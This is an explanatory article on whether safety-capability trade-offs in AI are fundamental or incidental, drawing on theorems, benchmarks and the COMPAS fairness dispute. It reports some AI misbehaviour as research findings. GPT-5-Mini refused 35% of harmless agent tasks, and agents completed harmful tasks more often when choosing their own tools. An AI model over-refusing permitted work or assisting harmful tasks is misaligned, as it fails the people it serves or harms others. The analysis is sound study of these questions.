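# Telling fundamental trade-offs from incidental ones between safety and capability

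## What a trade-off claim says

A safety-capability trade-off occurs when making an AI system safer, fairer or more robust makes it worse at something else people want from it. Researchers have reported such trade-offs in many kinds of system. Image-recognition programs that resist tampering tend to label ordinary pictures less accurately. Risk scores that meet one standard of fairness between groups can fail another. Chat assistants that learn to avoid harm start to refuse harmless requests. Networks that learn a new task lose the ability to do an old one.

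People dispute whether the loss had to happen. A trade-off is *fundamental* if no system can escape it under the conditions one holds fixed, such as the definitions, the data distribution, the available information and the resources. It is *incidental* if some other system can avoid or reduce it under the same conditions. Developers have to decide how much of one good to give up for the other when the trade-off is fundamental, but may do better to look for another method when it is incidental. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) called the evidence mixed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, an agenda of open research problems. Serious trade-offs had persisted for years in image recognition, but it was less clear that language models had a problem of the same size.

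### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, on labelled examples. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's labels mostly match the given ones. The examples come from a data distribution, meaning the source of the inputs and how often each kind appears. The classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs it labels correctly.

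An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an adversary changes each one within a set limit. Since the adversary may leave an input alone, a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its standard accuracy. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the model on inputs altered to fool it.

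A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and can also make it better at a task such as programming. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

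### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a laboratory scores two assistants out of 100. The first gets 70 on safety and 90 on capability, and the second gets 80 on both. Gaining ten points of safety seems to require giving up ten points of capability. Then someone builds a third assistant that scores 85 on safety and 92 on capability, beating the other two on both measures.

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable systems that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on the other. Achievable systems include ones that nobody has built yet. The first two assistants were the best that anyone had built, and a plot of them would have looked like a frontier, but they were well inside the real one. Plotting more systems does not fix this if they all come from one method. A hundred versions of the same assistant, each with one setting turned a little further, will trace a smooth and persuasive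 curve that shows only the trade-off within that method.

The third assistant proves only that the original loss was avoidable. Safety and capability can still conflict. If a fourth assistant scored 95 on safety and 85 on capability, the trade-off between it and the third would be much like the one between the second and the first.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses the frontier to separate two ways of gaining safety. Better safety techniques push the frontier outwards, so the developer gains more safety for each sacrifice of usefulness. With a larger safety budget, the developer sacrifices more usefulness. Both make the system safer, and a reader who sees only the safety score cannot tell which happened.

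### Fundamental relative to what

Whether a trade-off is fundamental depends on how much of the situation we hold fixed, and it helps to list the levels in order.

1. **The definitions.** If "helpful" means complying with every request and "harmless" means refusing some of them, the two conflict whatever anyone builds. The only way out is to change a definition, and then one has to ask whether the new one still captures what people cared about.
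2. **The data distribution.** Two definitions may conflict in one population and agree in another. The best-known fairness theorems, for instance, apply only where the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true.
3. **The information the system has.** An assistant that cannot tell a worried parent from a poisoner has to give both the same answer. With a reliable sign of who is asking, it could treat them differently.
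4. **The amount of data and computation.** A system with both properties may exist and still take more examples, or more computing time, than anyone has.
5. **The training method.** The resources may suffice, and the algorithm in use may simply not find the system.

Disproving a trade-off claim at one level does not disprove it at another. Someone who removes a loss by collecting ten times as much data has shown that the data distribution did not force it, but a team with only the original data still faces the same loss.

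Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, applied this kind of list to the weakness of classifiers. They named four mutually exclusive explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They then constructed a task that separates these explanations. A simple method learns the task quickly if robustness does not matter. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But no efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data can find it, and this class includes most known learning methods. The conflict on that task is therefore fundamental given the limits on computation, but incidental given only the data distribution. The task is artificial,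 so it shows that this can happen but leaves open whether it happens with photographs.

Bubeck and colleagues also discuss a task at the other end of the list. Gilmer and colleagues trained neural networks to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on, and the networks had adversarial examples nearly everywhere. Simply measuring the point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly, so the vulnerability came entirely from the choice of network.

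### Impossibility results and existence proofs

An impossibility result proves that no system of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of, can have two or more stated properties together. An existence proof needs only one system, built or mathematically constructed, that has all of those properties. The distance-measuring rule for spheres is one such system. Human vision is arguably another, since Bubeck and colleagues note that it seems to be both accurate and robust, which counts against the idea that no robust image classifier exists.

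Failed attempts, however many, do not prove an impossibility. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked the assistant Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they posed as the likely target and asked what tactics to expect, it gave a list that a bully could use equally well. They point out that this example cannot settle whether helping the target must also help the bully, since other advice might help only the target.

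So they turned to a proof. A defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. An AI with unlimited computing power offers advice. The theorem concerns three properties:

- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
- The advice is public, because the AI cannot tell who is asking.

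No AI can have all three if the attacker can compute whatever the defender can and can also solve systems of linear equations. Public advice that reveals the defender's best strategy to her also reveals it to the attacker. In almost all such games, he can use her best strategy to identify which of his moves are good replies to it, then solve a set of linear equations to find the mixture of those moves that is his own best strategy.

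Any two of the properties are compatible, as long as the attacker could not have succeeded without help. The AI can tell only the defender, tell everyone everything, or say nothing. Mattsson and colleagues therefore recommend going through an impossibility result "axiom by axiom" to see what one could give up. Dropping the third property means screening users or asking follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than a bully. In the terms of the list above, the conflict is fundamental given the information the AI has, but more information may remove it.

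The theorem also leaves open how much harm the AI could avoid by being slightly less than maximally helpful, a question the researchers found hard to answer within that model. In a second model, where the players lack facts instead of computing power, they found a game in which public advice can favour the defender. The world is in one of four equally likely states. The defender profits from knowing the state in two of them, and the attacker does in the other two. If the AI publicly announces the state every time, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces only the two states that favour her and gives the same uninformative message in the others, her average rises to 3/4. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerned different games and a different kind of ignorance.

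Impossibility proofs are hard to apply to new settings when their assumptions are unstated. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of these theorems and found some too specific to apply widely and others dependent on implicit assumptions. The phrase "no robust classifier exists" can have a weak meaning, that every classifier has some weak point, perhaps one too hard for any attacker to find. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) uses a much stronger one, in which a single efficient adversary alters inputs so that no efficient classifier does better than chance on them.

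Existence proofs are harder when one of the two properties is safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which has to show what a system can do, with safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. One success establishes an ability, but safety has to hold for every input an adversary might try. A new model with top marks on a safety test and a capability test therefore proves that the two scores can occur together. Whether it proves the same about safety and capability depends on how adversarial the safety test was.

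### Upper and lower bounds

Theorems about trade-offs often bound a loss. A lower bound means that every system of the stated kind loses at least a certain amount, so if the bound is above zero, some loss is necessary. An upper bound guarantees that the loss is at most a certain amount, which is compatible with no loss.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on error under demographic parity, a rule that requires a lender to approve the same share of two groups. Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers would repay a loan and 40% of the other. If the lender approves 50% of each, at least 10% of each group get the wrong decision. If it approves 60%, there may be no errors in the first group, but at least 20% of the second get the wrong decision. Under any method that satisfies demographic parity, the two error rates add up to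 at least 20 points, the gap between the base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This bound depends on the definition of fairness. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a rule requiring equal accuracy for both groups still allows a perfect predictor.

Compare Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They studied what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model for some task while a penalty, of strength λ, holds its behaviour close to a set of safety examples. Their theorem on capability has this form:

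capability loss ≤ λ × Σ p(x) · D(x)

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. p(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and D(x) measures how far apart the two datasets' desired answers to x are. The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. If the two sets of prompts do not overlap, the sum is empty and the bound is zero. Since the loss cannot be negative, the theorem then proves that safety causes no loss of capability, assuming that the model is flexible enough to produce the desired answers.

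Where the prompts do overlap, the two datasets can conflict. If the safety data pair a question with a refusal and the task data pair it with an answer, no model can match both. But showing that such a conflict exists takes a separate argument, because the ceiling on the loss can rise with λ without the loss itself rising. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and found a loss. Across five settings of λ, a better fit to the task came with a worse fit to the alignment data. The loss was smallest when the task was editing code, whose prompts had little in common with the alignment data. This is decent evidence about one method on one model, but it is weaker evidence about safety than the title suggests, because the "alignment data" were general instructions, such as summarising and reasoning problems, used in place of safety examples.

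### Why a constraint cannot help, and how little follows

There is a much shorter argument that safety must cost something, and it needs almost no assumptions. Take all the systems that one could build and score them on some objective. Now admit only the safe ones. Every safe system was already in the larger collection, so the best safe system cannot score higher than the best system overall. In symbols, if C is a part of S, then

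max over C ≤ max over S.

This argument is correct, but it proves little because it applies to any constraint on anything. It shows only that the best safe system scores at most as high as the best system overall. The two scores are equal whenever the top-scoring system happens to be safe, and if they differ, the argument doesn't show whether the gap is a thousandth of a point or fifty points. It also compares the best possible systems, which nobody trains. In practice, a constraint can steer training to a better system than it would have found without the constraint.

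The argument also requires the same objective on both sides of the comparison, but people often switch objectives without noticing. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), a blog post, illustrates this with language models. A pretrained model can produce a far wider range of text than a fine-tuned one, but it is close to useless for most commercial purposes. Fine-tuning narrows that range, which creates most of the economic value. The post adds that the ability to plan billions of years ahead has no value to current customers, so a constraint that removed it would barely reduce the model's commercial value.

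These are favorable examples, though. A model that is good at biology research may also help someone make a biological weapon, and Anwar and colleagues warn that removing the dangerous knowledge might reduce capabilities more broadly. Some constraints remove things that people want, and how much they remove has to be measured.

### Two posts about the alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the usual name for the ability, time or computation that developers give up to make a system safe. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The page's two extremes are "No Tax", where alignment loses no performance, and "Max Tax", where it loses all performance. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits the tax into lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. Leike would measure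 lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. For example, if the aligned model always needs two attempts to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%.

Definitions differ on whether the tax can be negative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safety-trained model's score on a set of general tests from the pretrained model's score, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "safety tax" as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. This definition assumes a loss that ought to be tested by experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) surveys the evidence and concludes that it supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming an unavoidable loss.

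Two posts in the AI safety community appear to contradict each other, in large part because they use different baselines. In October 2021 Steven Byrnes published "Safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Byrnes imagines a dial that runs from "more safe but less capable" to the reverse, and finds such dials everywhere. Testing before release takes staff and computing power away from building the next system. Human approval of each plan slows the AI down. Restricting its access to money and the internet limits what it can do, and so does holding it to laws and customs. Byrnes argues that people shouldn't reject a safety proposal merely because it comes with a dial, and should ask how much capability it would give up.

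"The case for a negative alignment tax", from September 2024, argues that safety methods can make a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF. After RLHF, GPT-4 was both safer and far more useful than its base model, and competing companies adopted the method because it made their products better.

Byrnes compares a system with the same system at a different setting of a dial, such as the amount of testing. He grants that some testing helps capability, because the developers learn how their system works, but says the trade-off starts when further testing holds capability back more than this learning helps. The 2024 post compares a system that had alignment training with one that had none. Both can be right, because a new method may push the frontier outwards and still leave a dial to set once a system reaches it. The 2024 post accepts that marginal choices between performance and alignment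 would remain after the whole curve had shifted.

Neither post proves its general claim. A later post on the same forum observed that listing dials, as Byrnes does, is a weak way to show that something is unavoidable unless one also shows that every proposal must include at least one of them. The RLHF example depends on the choice of baseline. One commenter objected that RLHF teaches a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, so the fair baseline would be a model with the same training for helpfulness alone. The commenter expected such a model to be at least as capable, which would make the tax on harmlessness positive after all. This disagreement is factual, so a definition can't resolve it.

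Another commenter thought the phrase covered three different quantities. The first is how much harder it is to build the nearest friendly transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) than the nearest dangerous one. The second is how much harder we should expect building transformative AI to be if we assume it turns out friendly than if we make no such assumption. The third is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average. RLHF could make the third negative while the first two stayed positive, because a method that improves today's products may do little to make a safe and very powerful system easier to build than an unsafe one. The 2024 post's authors accepted the distinction but replied that they were hoping for something narrower than a negative value for the third quantity. They wanted methods that improve safety and capability together, so that even a developer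 who cared only about capability would adopt them.

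## Measuring the cost against the right baseline

The dispute over RLHF was about which model to compare with the safety-trained one. Anyone measuring a trade-off has to make the same choice before explaining the result. With the wrong comparison, a researcher can end up explaining a trade-off that doesn't exist or missing a real one.

In the simplest case, the cost of a safety measure is the system's score without the measure minus its score with it. Ideally, the two versions differ in nothing else and have the same architecture (the layout and size of the network), training data, computing budget and tuning effort.

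Even a perfect pair of models gives only two points on a curve. Suppose a developer trains one classifier at four strengths of adversarial training. Its standard accuracy goes from 95% to 94%, 92% and 84%, while its robust accuracy goes from 0% to 35%, 48% and 52%. Testing only the weakest and strongest settings would show an 11-point loss in standard accuracy for a 52-point gain in robust accuracy. The full curve shows that standard accuracy fell by one point over the first 35 points of that gain and by eight over the last four. It also allows a fair comparison with a rival method, because the accuracy lost under each can be compared at the same level of robustness.

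### Robust classifiers against ordinary ones

Papers on robust classifiers usually give the standard and robust accuracy of the new model and leave out what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing number for 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every entry. The gap is

Δ = a − r,

where a is the robust classifier's standard accuracy and r is that of an ordinary, or "vanilla", classifier. A negative gap is a cost.

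The largest group consists of 98 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under the usual attack limit, the adversary may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. These classifiers average 87.5% standard accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. How much accuracy they appear to have lost depends on r:

| Ordinary classifier used as the baseline | Its standard accuracy | Mean gap (points) |
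|---|---|---|
| Best on a public leaderboard | 99.5% | −12.0 |
| Best by the year the robust classifier appeared | 99.5% (median) | −11.9 |
| Median of the leaderboard | 98.9% | −11.4 |
| Same or similar architecture | 96.0% (median) | −7.6 |
| Same architecture only | 96.0% (median) | −7.9 |

A company choosing between a robust classifier and the best ordinary classifier available would want the first row. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs the last two. Roughly 4 of the 12 points come from comparing the robust classifiers with better architectures, not from adversarial training.

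Bunzel matched the architectures by hand, using accuracies published in the original papers and in public code collections. This produced a baseline for 184 of the 186 classifiers, but 94 of those baselines are proxies. Robustness researchers often use unusually large networks, and for many of these nobody had published an accuracy from ordinary training. For example, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16 is WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer and narrower layers.

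Using a proxy as the baseline can hide a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a different, weaker attack limit, the most robust classifier scores 95.51%, slightly above the 95.34% of its baseline, the smaller WideResNet, but a full-sized ordinary network might well have scored higher. Nine classifiers in that group have exact matches, and all nine score at least 0.84 points below them. Under the usual limit, the proxies make little difference to the average gap, as the last two rows of the table show. They may matter more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The gap there shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.0 when only classifiers with exact matches are counted, but just 10 of the 38 have one, and those ten may differ from the rest in other ways.

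A robust classifier and its baseline can have exactly the same architecture and still differ in how they were trained. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers used additional training images. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from older training recipes even where improved ones existed. Both choices can make the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is, since the robust classifier may have had advantages that its baseline lacked. Bunzel proposes training and testing both kinds of classifier under one protocol, which nobody has yet done for the whole leaderboard.

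Better baselines would make measurements of the gap more accurate, but they couldn't show that it is inherent, because the gap describes classifiers that people built with the methods they had at the time. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers published in 2018 averaged 87.1% standard accuracy, and those from 2023 averaged 93.2%, though the average slipped to 91.4% in 2024. Much of the 2018 gap was therefore not fundamental. The entry closest to the best ordinary classifier, 4.3 points behind, combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, which is a different method from simply training harder. The gap still might not close, and could shrink for years and then stop at three points. Finding out whether some gap must remain takes either a lower bound on the lost accuracy or a robust classifier that loses none. Explaining why robust classifiers lose accuracy takes other kinds of evidence.

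### Why comparing different models misleads

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under the usual limit average 93.7% standard accuracy, six points above the average for the whole group of 98. These classifiers differ in size, training data and method, so the gap doesn't show that robustness improves accuracy. A better network can score higher on both measures and still be less accurate than it would be if it had not been made robust.

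In an invented example, a small model can score 40 on safety and 50 on capability, or 50 and 40, depending on how its developer trains it. A large model can score 70 and 80, or 80 and 70. Each developer has to give up ten points of one to gain ten points of the other. But across all four versions, the correlation between safety and capability is 0.8, on a scale from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The correlation is positive because the large model scores higher on both, which hides the trade-off each developer faces.

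Biologists ran into this problem decades ago. An animal that spends energy on offspring can't spend the same energy on its own survival, but field studies often found that the animals with more offspring also lived longer. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained in 1986 that this can happen when animals differ more in how much energy they acquire than in how they divide it. In the same way, rich families tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars than poor ones, although no family can spend the same money twice.

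A short identity makes the condition exact. For a safety score x and a capability score y,

4 × cov(x, y) = var(x + y) − var(x − y).

The covariance on the left has the same sign as the correlation. On the right, the first term measures how much the models' total scores vary, and the second measures how much the difference between their two scores varies. In the invented example, the terms are 900 and 100, so the covariance is 200 and the two scores tend to rise together. If the sample includes only the large model's two versions, their totals are equal, so the first term is zero and the correlation is −1. The sign therefore depends on which models are in the sample.

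The opposite mistake is to infer a trade-off because scores move in opposite directions across models, when no single model faces one. For example, one design may be accurate but fragile and another inaccurate but sturdy, yet adding layers to either would improve both measures.

### Four studies that compared across models

Something close to this happened in Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. They took 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers and measured how large a change an attacker needed to fool each one. More accurate classifiers generally needed smaller changes, and the study concluded that designers who pursued accuracy alone had sacrificed robustness. For one attack the fitted relation was

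size of change = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate).

On this line, fooling AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% accuracy, takes a change of about 0.038 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Fooling NASNet, a 2017 network with 82.7% accuracy, takes only 0.011.

Su and colleagues fitted the line only to the classifiers on the Pareto frontier of their sample. Any such frontier slopes downwards by construction, because it excludes every classifier that another beats on both accuracy and robustness. The downward slope therefore isn't a finding, though the smooth logarithmic shape is. Away from the frontier, a small network called MobileNet-0.50-160 had an accuracy of only 59.1% and was also among the easiest to fool.

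Within three of the families, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception, the relation was reversed. Deeper versions were slightly more robust on this measure and mostly more accurate. ResNet's accuracy rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture mattered more to robustness than size. Their comparison shows that the most accurate designs of 2017 were fragile. It does not establish whether accuracy made them fragile, because the study compared finished networks and did not vary the strength of any robust training.

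Language models often show the reverse pattern. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected scores for dozens of models on a range of capability tests and used the single component along which the models varied most as a general capability score. For chat models, this component accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order as this score. On ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, the rank correlation was 0.82. The average correlation between two capability tests was 0.68, so by this standard ETHICS behaved like one more capability test. The researchers warned that a company could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

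That is a sound reason to distrust the score as a measure of safety, but it doesn't show that making a model safer leaves its capabilities intact. Nobody had made a single model safer and then measured its other abilities. The same limit applies to the result that looks like a trade-off. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was almost the same in base models, which had no chat training, so chat training alone is unlikely to explain it. But larger models also differ from smaller ones in their data and much else, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

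Ren and colleagues also found that a common measure of calibration misleads when it is used to compare models. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers often assess this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. For example, two models might answer questions with two possible answers, one always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, the other always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09 because the second is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A researcher who adjusts one model's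 confidence without changing its answers can still use the Brier score to see whether calibration improved.

Research on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, has produced both readings. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. They compared how the models behaved when choosing their own tools and when told which tool to use at each step. Every model refused fewer harmful tasks when it chose its own tools, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's refusal rate dropped from 70% to 27%. They call this a "fundamental Complexity-Safety Tradeoff".

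This comparison is better than the ones above because it changes the task and keeps the model the same. But it doesn't show that the trade-off is fundamental. The drop ranged from 7 to 43 points. GPT-5 lost 14 points and refused more harmful tasks than Qwen3-235B-Thinking in both conditions, so the tasks don't make a 43-point loss unavoidable. Some of the extra refusals in the easier condition also came from a greater readiness to refuse anything, rather than from better judgment. GPT-5-Mini refused 35% of the harmless tasks when it received the tools, up from 10% when it chose them.

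The same paper says Qwen3-235B-Instruct "largely defies" the trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. This is a different trade-off from the one the paper claims, and the model still lost 19 points to the complexity effect. When it chose its own tools, it refused 74% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. With only 60 harmless tasks, zero refusals is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. GPT-5 refused 78% of the harmful tasks and 8% of the harmless ones. This comparison doesn't show what either model would have to give up to match the other's better score.

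*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 570 cases in which an agent must work through a long task safely, although the user's instructions are ambiguous or the user is trying to trick it. Models that followed instructions better also tended to act more safely. When the user was malicious, Claude-4.5-Sonnet acted safely in 96% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3%. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the leading commercial models are safer because they follow instructions better, reason better and have had more safety tuning. If so, the correlation mixes the effects of capability and safety work, and can't show whether the safety work reduced capability.

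An appendix to the same paper reports a small test in which four open models were given an extra instruction describing common attacks, then tried 56 harmless tasks. Compared with their results without the instruction, one model completed five fewer tasks, one completed three fewer, one completed the same number and one completed two more. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of this, and the model that had improved did slightly worse on a second set of 20 tasks. The test also covered only weak models, all of which had acted safely less than 10% of the time in the main experiment, and the paper reports that such instructions did little for weaker models. The loss in capability was therefore small, but the models probably didn't become much safer.

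### Safety scores that depend on capability

Comparing a model with itself still requires choosing which version to test. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its earlier safety training, even if the new data are harmless. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but have tested them with different training settings, harmful questions and judges. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first choose the settings as a practitioner would, by how well the model does the new task, and only then measure safety.

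In one study, researchers fine-tuned four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge whether the answers were harmful. In most cases, harmful answers became more common in the first one or two passes and then less common, while accuracy on the new task generally kept rising. A study that stopped after one or two passes would have measured the safety of models that few people would choose to use.

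Capability can also distort the safety score. Models trained on ARC, a multiple-choice dataset, learned to answer with a single letter, and some then replied to harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter gives no harmful information. The score can also overstate safety. Ma and colleagues observed that some agents seemed safer on more complicated tasks only because they couldn't carry out the plan, and their failure counted as a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the responses are coherent before interpreting the safety score.

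The main comparison concerns SafeLoRA, a remedy for the safety lost in fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. SafeLoRA then compares the original chat model with the version from before alignment training, and treats the difference between them as the direction of safety. It projects the newly trained changes back towards that direction where they stray too far from it. Because this happens after training, one can compare the same fine-tuned model with and without the correction.

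The researchers report the most accurate version for LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest versions for SafeLoRA. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses, both as percentages.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
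| Qwen-4B, mathematics | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

The first row shows why two data points are not enough. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B gave less than half as many harmful responses as the LoRA version and lost under one percentage point of accuracy. The safest version gave about a dozen fewer harmful responses than that, out of 1,840, but lost another 18 percentage points. Researchers could truthfully report that SafeLoRA barely reduces accuracy or that it reduces it severely, depending on which version they chose.

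The results also differ between model families. SafeLoRA generally made the Llama models safer but less accurate, although the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B gave more harmful responses than LoRA on science. On mathematics, both Qwen models had a SafeLoRA version that was safer and more accurate than the LoRA version, so the LoRA versions can't have been on the Pareto frontier. On science, SafeLoRA made Qwen-8B both less safe and less accurate. Testing only the Llama models on mathematics would have shown only a trade-off between safety and accuracy.

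Whether a model appears more or less safe after a change can depend on the test. After fine-tuning on mathematics with ordinary LoRA, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original chat model to the harmful questions in SORRY-Bench, but more to those in BeaverTails-Intent.

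## Checking an impossibility proof: equal error rates and calibration

A measured gap can't show that every possible system would have one, however carefully researchers choose the baseline. An impossibility proof can, but only for systems that meet its conditions. To see what a proof means in practice, a reader can list its conditions, drop them one at a time to see which of them produces the conflict, and then check how much of the conflict remains when they hold only roughly. The best-known example in AI came from a dispute about a tool that American courts use to predict crime.

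### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire to score criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares defendants' scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk".

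| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low-risk rating | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk rating | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

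The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated higher-risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were rated low-risk. Black non-reoffenders were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to be rated low-risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. It measured this by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated higher-risk who reoffended. Other critics of the investigation added that the scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

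The two sides were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 black defendants mistakenly rated higher-risk make up 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of those rated higher-risk. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so the first share is higher for black defendants and the second is higher for white defendants. The two shares are easy to confuse. ProPublica's published answer to Northpointe said that the tool had misclassified 45% of the black defendants with higher-risk ratings, but the correct figure is 37%.

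The statistician Andrew Gelman told the journalists that such a system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's. The judge needs to know how far to trust a rating, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting the wrong one.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in the dataset that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so the investigation's main finding still holds. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, the PPV for all defendants would drop from 61% to about 52%. The calculations below use the original figures because the two sides argued about those.

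### The two theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that state a probability. They asked when a score can meet three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** The scores are calibrated in each group separately, so a score of 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome in both.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
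- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Call a group's base rate p, the average score of its members who have the outcome y, and the average score of its other members x. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p. Therefore

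(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, then so does p/(1 − p), and the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, calibration requires the others to average 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%.

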